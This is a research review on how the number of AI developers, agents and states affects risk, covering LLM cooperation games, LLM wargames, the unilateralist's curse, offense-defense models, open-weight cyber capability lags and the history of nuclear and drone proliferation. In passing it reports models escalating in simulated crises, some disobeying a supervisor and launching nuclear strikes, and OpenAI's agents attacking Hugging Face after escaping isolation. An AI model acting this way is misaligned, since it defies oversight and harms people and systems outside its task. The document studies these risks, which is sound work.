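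In larger groups, a player's choice also has less effect on its own reward. In the public goods game, a player who contributes a point gets half of it back in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64, so the result for this game partly reflects a lower return on contributing. The shared-resource game is more informative because the stock grows with the group and the harvest available to each player starts out the same. If everyone else harvests moderately, one heavy harvester reduces what is left by 25% in a group of four and by less than 2% in a group of 64, so a selfish player in the larger group has much less reason to hold back.

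Without copying, large groups didn't always fail. In the shared-resource game, groups using only Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size up to 256. Gemini's Collective strategies reached only about 50% of the best possible welfare in groups of 64, though even its Selfish strategies did well in groups of four. The collapse therefore depends on both what users copy and the number of players. The simulated users considered only payoffs, but real customers may stick with a familiar model or care how it treats others.

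The AI race, with about five frontier developers, is closer in size to the groups of four, while markets full of agents are closer to the groups of 64. The simulation with copying compared only these two sizes, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of frontier developers rose from five to ten.

More players can also mean less for each of them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports tests in GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource. The researchers raised the number of agents from five to 100 but kept the pool's capacity at 100 units, so each agent's sustainable share shrank to a twentieth. With 100 agents, more than 20% tried to take too much in the first round under each of four existing methods for guiding them. Almost none did under a new method that divides the sustainable harvest by the number of agents. Some of the overuse may therefore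 have come from failing to work out a fair share, which would be easier to fix than greed.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) also found that scarcity matters. In its experiment, the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents determined whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed the group.

### Groups of copies and mixed groups

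Many of these experiments use copies of one model to represent independent actors. In the usual version of GovSim, for example, all five agents run on the same model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes. Copies may cooperate because they behave alike, and their cooperation may break down as soon as a different model joins.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this with a six-player game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Each player starts with 40 points and contributes 0, 2 or 4 points in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with a probability that the researchers vary. A player who contributes 2 points every round contributes exactly a fair share of the target.

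Replacing one member of a group with a different model could help or hurt the group, which adding another copy of the same model would not have revealed. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, but when one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Because the Gemini copies contributed exactly their share, one missing contribution was enough to make the group miss the target. Six copies of Qwen almost always failed, but five copies with one Grok 4.20, which habitually contributed more than its share, succeeded in most games.

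Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying models that earn more, and larger populations did better. With only six agents, all in one group, selection favoured Qwen, because the agent that contributes least always earns more than the rest of its group. At a 90% risk of loss, groups produced by this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With 30 agents mixing in different groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

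This doesn't necessarily contradict Willis and colleagues, who increased the number of players in each game. Huynh and colleagues kept that number at six and increased the number of agents available to play. Having more agents in separate groups can help cooperation if agents see which groups succeed and copy them. Developers can't learn to avoid an AI catastrophe this way, because they are all in the same group and can't watch another group fail first.

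The models' cooperation also did not reliably show that they understood the stakes. In the original human experiment with these rules, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk of loss was 90%, and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero and they had nothing to protect. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own cash payoff mattered cut its average zero-risk contribution from about 18 points to 0.3, but Grok still contributed nearly 37 of its 40 points after the same instruction. Several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy when asked, but contributed much the same regardless.

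Models that reason at length before acting may be less generous. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that such models free-ride in public goods games. It also cites many experiments in which people start out fairly cooperative but contribute less over repeated rounds. That decline over time doesn't show that people cooperate less in larger groups. The racing experiment with human players used only pairs, and the collective-risk game with human players used only groups of six, so those two experiments can't show it either.

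Group size can affect agreement as well as generosity. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied a coordination game in which the players have no conflict of interest. Interaction could create biases that no single model had, and the effect of adding agents was non-linear and differed between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested how strongly agents followed the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. This tendency stayed the same or grew slightly with group size, so the largest groups were probably at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on a bad view.

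### Simulated nations

In the best-known early experiment on AI and war, Rivera and others (2024) had language models play eight nations for 14 simulated days, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Each nation had its own identity and history, and chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and their escalation followed no predictable pattern.

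*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, although most of the models took some. Even rare nuclear actions matter if a single strike could start a war. Every simulation had eight nations, so we can't tell from the results whether two or four would have escalated less.

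Xu and others reported similar behaviour in 2025 from 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem. A separate test by Jensen and others found large differences between models, with Llama 3.1 8B escalating far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Behaviour also varied with the country a model played, and models were most aggressive as the United States. If the choice of model and country changes the result this much, the effect of adding a ninth nation to a simulation may depend more on that nation's model and role than on the number of nations.

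*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats, but they differed greatly in how readily they carried them out. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated its chosen action to represent an accident. But it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, which left little room for error.

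The models in those crises never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. If real systems behaved the same way, they could miss settlements that would leave both sides better off, even with only two parties involved. The simulation can't show that they would, because its designers decided how much a side lost by conceding and how much a war destroyed.

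## When one actor out of many can do the damage

Some harms need only one willing or mistaken actor. A single group can release a pathogen, and a single developer can publish weights that every other developer would have kept private. If each of N actors has a probability p of causing such a harm in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one actor causes no harm, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that none of them does. If p is 1% a year, the chance of harm in a year is about 5% with five actors, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. More years raise the chance just as more actors do, so five actors have a 39% chance of causing harm at some point in ten years.

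The formula assumes that the actors behave independently. The 200 actors might instead form ten groups of 20 whose members always do the same thing, perhaps because they rely on copies of one model. The chance of any harm in a year would then drop from 87% to about 10%, but any harm would come from at least 20 actors at once. Actors may also imitate one another, in which case the first attack makes a second more likely.

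The formula also gives every actor the same p. If fifty careful actors each have a 0.1% chance of doing the damage, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. Adding another 50 like them would raise it to about 10%, whereas adding a single reckless actor with a 20% chance instead would raise it to about 24%. Most newcomers who gain access to cheap AI are probably ordinary businesses with a tiny p, so the overall risk depends heavily on whether a few dangerous actors are among them.

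The last assumption is that all the actors are equally able to do the damage. If 200 actors each have a 1% chance of trying but only one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of harm is 18%. Nobody has a good estimate of each actor's chance of causing catastrophic harm, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 actors, the overall chance of harm is 2% if each actor's chance is 0.01%, and 87% if it is 1%.

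### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning actors can do damage if they misjudge the effects of their actions. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one who thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts too often because any member can act alone, even if everyone wants what is best for all.

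In their model, an act has a true value V for the world, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is:

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. The most optimistic actor determines whether the act happens, and its estimate is too high by about 1.2 on average in a group of five and by 2.2 in a group of 50. This happens even though none of the actors is biased and the average of their estimates gets more accurate as the group grows.

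Very harmful acts are harder to mistake for good ones, but a large group can still make mistakes that a small one would almost never make. If V is −3, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is under 1% with five actors and 24% with 200.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. The table compares four ways for five actors to decide, using the same model.

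| Who decides | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five can act alone | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One of the five decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority votes | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting works well because a single very optimistic or pessimistic estimate can't determine the result. It loses this advantage if the actors' errors are highly correlated, for instance because they all asked the same AI model for advice.

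Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it, the simplest of which is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This may fail if the actors can't identify one another, if the evidence is dangerous to share, or if they still disagree afterwards.

Each actor could also require a higher estimate of an act's value before going ahead. An actor about to act can treat the others' inaction as evidence that its own estimate is too high. If the true values of possible acts follow the same bell curve as the errors, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. With four actors, this threshold cuts the chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But few people could calculate such a threshold for a real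 decision.

Actors can also keep their own opinions but let a group or institution decide. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Deferring to national law is less reliable for AI because it may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, so that the country with the most favourable view of an act permits it.

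A vote also requires deciding who can take part. If only actors able to carry out the act can vote, they may be a skewed sample, because those who thought the act harmful may never have developed the ability. Extending the vote to everyone affected would help correct this, but is much harder to organise.

The main objection is that the principle would have blocked many useful acts. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly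 that the curse brought it closer to the right level.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse doesn't apply to agents as such. Actors that allow for the curse by using the higher threshold make far fewer mistakes, which supports this objection. But one actor that doesn't allow for it can undo much of the benefit. If four out of five actors show perfect restraint and the fifth acts on its own estimate, an act worth −1 still goes ahead 16% of the time. A malicious actor would ignore the principle.

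Publishing a model's weights fits the unilateralist's curse well, because any developer can publish its own and nobody can undo the release. It is less clear that other developers should have a vote, because the curse is defined for actors who care only about the common good. A company that sells access to its models may object to a free competitor whether or not that competitor is dangerous.

### Whether wider access favours attackers or defenders

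The harm one actor can do depends on how well others can defend themselves, and cheaper AI helps both sides. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks. In these models, when both sides invest more, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In the cyberattack model, both sides search a defender's software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an intruder could exploit. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it too. If there are M flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the average number that the attacker can use is:

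A × (M − D)/M

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can use nine of them. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if each finds all 100, to zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each can find half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

Adding attackers increases the danger when attackers and defenders each find only some of the flaws. If the defender and five independent attackers each find 50 of 100 flaws, the defender will miss about 48 that at least one attacker finds, compared with 25 if there is a single attacker. The number of attackers matters much less once defenders find nearly everything. If they each find 90 flaws, going from one attacker to five raises the number only from nine to about ten.

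In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that both sides' highly optimised tools may find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. But defenders can't catch up if new software adds flaws faster than they can find them.

Defenders also have to get their fixes to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can therefore still exploit a flaw for some time after both sides know about it, which the theoretical model rules out.

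More investment by both sides doesn't always end up favouring defenders. Defenders must be able to cover almost every weak point, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence. If one interceptor is aimed at each missile and stops it 80% of the time, 20 out of 100 missiles get through on average. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 200 get through.

Biological attacks may be even worse. One proposal for protecting society from widely available AI, called "defensive acceleration", is to invest heavily in defensive technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about this proposal because biological weapons appear much easier to develop than to defend against.

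Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies shift the balance much. Part of the debate is about a long record of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure the balance. This seems right, because if attacks became easier, states could spend heavily on arms to deter them, which would keep deaths down.

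*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a large one. When the advantage is large, war is likely but tends to be quick and small, whereas a moderate advantage means that states need large arsenals to deter each other and that any war is large too. This result may not apply to a small group that can't be deterred.

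### How long defenders stay ahead

Defenders with access to the leading models have some time to prepare before many others can reproduce a dangerous capability. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call this time the "critical period."

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how long this period lasts for cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

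The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

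Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is based on the newer GLM-5.3. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Epoch AI's cyber index combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. AISI used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the lag grew between July and October. Both estimates are mostly longer than the four-month lag in general ability.

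A few months can make a large difference when models are improving quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means the best closed models can complete tasks about two to three times as long as open models can.

The lag between open-weight and closed models could soon change. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances, and UK AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly behind the most recent frontier models.

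The lag looks shorter on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on it. But this is only one benchmark, and the wider sets of tests are probably a better guide. All of these scores are also weak evidence of how models would perform against well-defended targets. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its tests didn't penalize models for setting off alerts.

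A six-month lead over open-weight models helps only defenders who can act within six months. Suppose a company takes four months to find a flaw, fix it and install the update, while a hospital takes nine. The company is safe before open-weight models can exploit the flaw, but the hospital is exposed for three months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that attackers also have stronger incentives than defenders to automate their work and face fewer barriers to doing so.

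Only some defenders have had access to the best models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given Mythos to around 40 organisations. Giving it to more organisations would protect more systems, but would also give attackers more ways to reach the model. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an attacker misuse its access, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 40 organisations and 98% with 400. Anthropic could still cut off access when it discovered the misuse, which would not be possible if the model's weights had been published.

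Competition between frontier developers can also shorten the period. Anthropic had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, but Axios reported that GPT-5.5 had put this estimate in doubt by early May. OpenAI gave only vetted defenders access to its least restricted models, so the capability didn't immediately become available to everyone when a second developer had it.

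In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with Western intelligence agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious actors. But if open-weight models still lag the best models by several months, restricting the best models at least delays malicious actors' access to those capabilities.

Open-weight models can help defenders who lack access to closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A critic quoted in the article replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also has far more AI expertise than most potential victims, so its experience may not be typical.

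### From a harmful act to a wider conflict

One actor's harmful act can lead to conflict between larger actors. There is good evidence that capable models spread within months, and some evidence that attackers use them. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. The claim that such attacks will start conflicts between states is based mostly on argument rather than evidence.

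One actor can also do damage without attacking anyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, one of which goes ahead although the other 19 think it unwise. They warn that actors who disagree about an initiative could end up in a wasteful struggle, with some trying to undo what others have done.

After an attack, the victim may blame the wrong party. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) suggests that AI could make attacks harder to trace and therefore less risky to launch. By contrast, Garfinkel and Dafoe mention work by Jon Lindsay suggesting that the effort needed to hide an attack and to trace it may change with scale in a way that ultimately favours defenders.

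When more actors are able to carry out an attack, it is harder to work out who did, even if the clues are as good as before. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid, and the clues are nine times as likely if a rival state did it as if someone else did. If investigators initially think there is a 50% chance that the rival was responsible, the clues raise this to 90%. If cheap AI has enabled so many others to do it that the initial chance is only 10%, the same clues raise it to 50%.

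A government that understands this may be slower to retaliate. Having more suspects could therefore prevent some conflicts, but it would also make attackers less afraid of punishment. If a government still starts from the old 50% estimate, it will be 90% sure that its rival was responsible, but it will be wrong half the time.

Misattribution leads to a larger conflict only if the victim retaliates and the retaliation escalates. To take invented numbers, suppose victims blame the wrong state after one attack in ten, they retaliate in one in ten of those cases, and one in ten of those retaliations starts a larger conflict. Only one attack in 1,000 would then lead to a larger conflict, but 100 attacks a year would still carry about a 10% annual risk. The real risk could be far lower if governments investigate carefully and talk to each other before responding.

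Automation could leave them less time to do so. Clarke and Whittlestone describe border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on each other, and planning systems that wrongly warn of an imminent attack. They offer both as possibilities and give no evidence of how likely either is.

A state can also use a proxy, such as a criminal group, to attack a rival and then deny responsibility. The denial is more believable when many groups could have acted alone. Cheap AI may also weaken the state's control over its proxies, because a group that can download a capable model depends less on the state for expertise. The state might then get the blame for an attack it didn't want.

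Small groups can set off large conflicts. The First World War began after conspirators with links to Serbian military intelligence assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible, and the dispute drew in their allies. But many attacks by small groups never lead to war, and in 1914 the great powers were already divided into hostile alliances.

AI projects could themselves become targets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers a world where states slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. It argues that this arrangement would be stable only if states could see a good deal of each other's projects, and it leaves open whether actual sabotage would escalate.

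## Are many powers more dangerous than few?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether a multipolar world, with three or more great powers, is more prone to war than a bipolar world, with two. They have evidence from real wars, which the models of AI races lack, but that evidence is about states rather than companies or software.

### The case for several powers and the case for two

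Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards many. With only two camps, every dispute sets the same states against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, so disputes are less likely to turn into lasting hostility. Each power also has to divide its attention among more rivals, which should make any one arms race less intense.

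The argument about attention is weaker than it looks, because milder rivalries can add up to the same increase in arms spending. Suppose two rival powers each spend an extra 80 cents on arms for every extra dollar the other spends. If one adds $1 billion, they keep reacting to each other until it has added $2.8 billion in total and its rival has added $2.2 billion. Suppose instead that there are five powers, and each spends only an extra 20 cents for every extra dollar that any rival spends. If one adds $1 billion, it ends up adding $1.7 billion in total, and the other four add $0.8 billion each. Total spending rises by $5 billion in both cases.

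Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view because he thought powers with many rivals to watch would misjudge them more often. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred both. They were also strong enough to restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. By contrast, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in 1914 because it feared losing its one major European ally.

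Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by "bipolar". Waltz focused mainly on how many states are strong, while Deutsch and Singer focused mainly on how states align with one another. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) separated the two meanings and tested them on wars involving the major powers between 1815 and 1965.

### What the record of wars shows

Wayman treated power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. He measured the size of a war in nation-months, the total number of months that all the countries involved spent fighting. Power was multipolar 34% of the time, and 27% of the wars began in those years. But three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of the wars under bipolarity.

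These figures imply that wars began a little over a quarter less often when power was multipolar, but that large wars began about twice as often, so counting only the number of wars would miss most of the danger. The difference in frequency is not statistically significant, and the difference in size shrinks if the cut-offs change.

Wayman measured how dispersed alliances were by dividing the number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. When alliances became more dispersed, less war followed in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but more war followed in the nineteenth. Wayman suggests that nineteenth-century states may have left their alliances because they already expected a war and wanted to keep their options open, but he didn't have the data to test this.

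The number of strong powers was almost uncorrelated with the pattern of alliances (0.01). Likewise, adding frontier AI developers doesn't determine whether they form two hostile camps. If Wayman's twentieth-century results carried over to AI, the worst arrangement would be several strong developers divided into an American and a Chinese bloc. The present situation is fairly close to that, although companies in the same country also compete with each other.

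Other studies reach different results, partly because they count different things. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the author of the AGI race model) found that twentieth-century wars were larger when there were more possible pairs of blocs. Wayman objects that this method gives every bloc the same weight. In 1960 a bloc of Finland and Mongolia raised the number of possible pairs from 45 to 55, and so counted as much as NATO. The number of possible pairs of AI agents is misleading for a similar reason.

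*Assumption Testing* (2023), a review by the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, finds that more wars occur under multipolarity but that they are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. This is nearly the reverse of Wayman's result, partly because the review covers all wars and Wayman's study covers only those of the major powers. The review also argues that the United States should embrace multipolarity, so its reading of a mixed literature may be skewed in multipolarity's favour.

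A war's length is another measure of how bad it is. In *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, Nilsson (2021) used five measures of polarity for 1816 to 1992 and found initial support for the idea that wars last longer on average when there are more powers. This fits Wayman's finding that wars under multipolarity are larger, since a longer war adds more nation-months.

The question is hard to answer mainly because there have been few bipolar systems. The best-known one, the Cold War, was also the first period with nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell from that case alone whether having two powers or having nuclear weapons kept the superpowers from fighting each other. The period was also not peaceful everywhere, since there were wars in Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. Even classifying a year by its number of powers is difficult, and the Stimson Center notes that three analyses put 1919 in three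 different categories.

The political scientist Ted Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559 as a comparison without nuclear weapons. The number of powers changed, but the level of instability did not. Hopf attributes the instability to the balance between attack and defence, including what leaders believed about it. One period isn't conclusive, but his result is a reason to avoid blaming the number of actors for harm that comes from a technology favouring attackers.

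The risk of war may rise with a third power and fall as more are added. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues from three ancient cases that systems with three powers are more prone to war than those with two or many. The two weaker powers usually combine against the strongest, and if one power suddenly declines, the others race to take what it has. Three cases are very few, but an average over all multipolar systems could hide such a pattern.

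The number of powers may also matter less than how fast it changes. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, suggests that leaders become uncertain because the structure of the international system changes, not because it has a particular structure. On this view, a world with ten established AI powers could be calmer than one moving quickly from two to four.

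In *War in the Modern Great Power System*, Levy (2014) found that wars between great powers became less frequent over five centuries but more serious in every respect except duration. Any comparison between an early multipolar period and a late bipolar one therefore also compares different weapons, economies and armies.

AI developers differ from great powers in ways that make it hard to apply any of these results. They have no armies, and most are subject to a government that can regulate them or stop them from acting against one another. New great powers have also appeared slowly, whereas a government or company can download a capable open-weight model in a day. Deutsch and Singer excluded radical changes in the effectiveness of weapons from their argument, and AI could cause such a change.

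### Whether nuclear weapons spread peace

Although Waltz preferred two great powers to several, he welcomed a slow spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders can easily misjudge who would win a conventional war, but can hardly misjudge what a nuclear strike would do to their cities. In Fearon's model, the prospect of such heavy losses widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Waltz later wrote that nuclear weapons restore much of the simplicity that a multipolar world lacks.

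Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a joint book in 1995, replied that the organisations that control nuclear weapons make mistakes. Military officers may favour striking a rival before it is ready, or neglect the costly work of protecting their own weapons from attack. Safeguards also fail. Sagan found that when the United States rushed to put missiles on alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base, a single crew could physically launch them without permission. American early-warning systems later produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, or nearly three a week.

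Each new nuclear state adds another organisation that could make such mistakes, and it may have less money and experience. Waltz answered that new nuclear states would have small arsenals, which are easier to guard, and strong reasons to guard them well. But a small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack, which gives its owner a reason to use it early.

The first statistical studies mostly supported Waltz on war. Asal and Beardsley (2007), in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior*, found that crises were more likely to end without violence when nuclear states were involved, and that war became less likely as the number of nuclear states in the crisis rose. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states and found that war was much less likely when both had nuclear weapons, although such pairs took more risks in smaller disputes.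 Disputes and war were both more likely when only one state had nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller (2015) re-examined these relationships in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly more or less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs of states. They noted that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight. An estimate that large is suspect because common statistical methods can produce an enormous effect from very little information when a group contains almost no wars.

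Researchers may learn little from the absence of war between nuclear-armed states. Suppose an ordinary pair of states has a 0.1% chance of going to war each year. Even if nuclear weapons had no effect, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no wars in 500 pair-years of data on nuclear pairs. Bell and Miller's result is therefore also compatible with a substantial deterrent effect that the data are too limited to detect.

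Bell and Miller's findings also changed for pairs with one nuclear state, which were more prone to low-level conflict but not to war. They think this is because states expand their interests after acquiring nuclear weapons, not because the weapons let weak states provoke strong ones safely.

Even if nuclear weapons make war rarer, they could increase its expected harm. Suppose that without them a pair of rivals has a 1% annual chance of a war that kills a million people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If nuclear weapons cut the chance to 0.05% but a war would then kill 50 million, the average rises to 25,000. In this example, the two rivals would have a 96% chance of going eighty years without a nuclear war.

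None of the three studies tests whether a world with 20 nuclear states would be safer than one with ten, because they compare pairs or individual crises. The analogy with AI has further problems:

- Copying: every bomb needs scarce enriched uranium or plutonium, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them almost for free.
- Secrecy: a nuclear test is hard to hide and a rival that knows about a weapon can be deterred by it, but a developer can keep a powerful model to itself.
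- Speed: building a nuclear arsenal usually takes years, which gives rivals time to adjust.
- Ownership: states own nuclear weapons, while private companies train most of the leading AI models and sell access to them.

AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the ability to retaliate after a devastating attack. Two states with equally good AI might still fear that whichever struck first would win, in which case the spread of AI would not recreate nuclear deterrence. Sagan's argument applies to AI more easily, because AI developers are organisations that make mistakes. OpenAI, for example, failed to keep its agents isolated from Hugging Face.

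### What happened when armed drones spread

Armed drones resemble cheap AI more closely than nuclear weapons do, because they have already reached small states and armed groups. In *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022), Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann studied which countries acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Autocracies became more likely to acquire them after China entered the export market around 2011. China attached fewer conditions to its sales than earlier suppliers, and this changed who had drones, much as Chinese open-weight models have widened access to AI.

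Drones and the skill to use them have spread beyond the original buyers in several ways. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, by Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang, describes how Russia tested Iranian Shahed designs in Ukraine and how lessons from the war were applied to weapons for the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. The United States captured a Shahed, copied it and put its own version into service.

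In Mexico, drone attacks by cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to Latin American cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly attack drones, but Kempkey and colleagues stress that the rise in attacks began before those reports. It isn't clear how many of the attacks replaced violence the cartels would otherwise have committed with guns.

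The drones sometimes mattered less than people assumed. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Syria's government in 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

Drones seem to make conflicts easier to start but less likely to escalate. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) notes an emerging consensus that leaders are more willing to begin operations when no pilot is at risk. In his wargames, national security professionals showed more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people in response would be disproportionate.

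If drones cause more confrontations but make each one less likely to escalate, the number of serious conflicts could rise or fall. If drones triple the number of confrontations and halve the chance that each one escalates, serious conflicts become 50% more common. If they double the number and cut the chance by two-thirds, serious conflicts fall by a third. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the claim that drones make escalation less likely, but they can't establish how large that effect is in real crises.

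The same restraint may not apply to AI. A government that loses a drone loses only a machine, but an AI cyberattack on a power grid or hospital could kill people. Drones also have to be built and transported one at a time, and their operators need practice. Someone who downloads an AI model can run many copies, and the model may supply some of the skill an operator would otherwise need. However, a drone can drop a bomb by itself, while most AI models need other equipment to cause physical harm.

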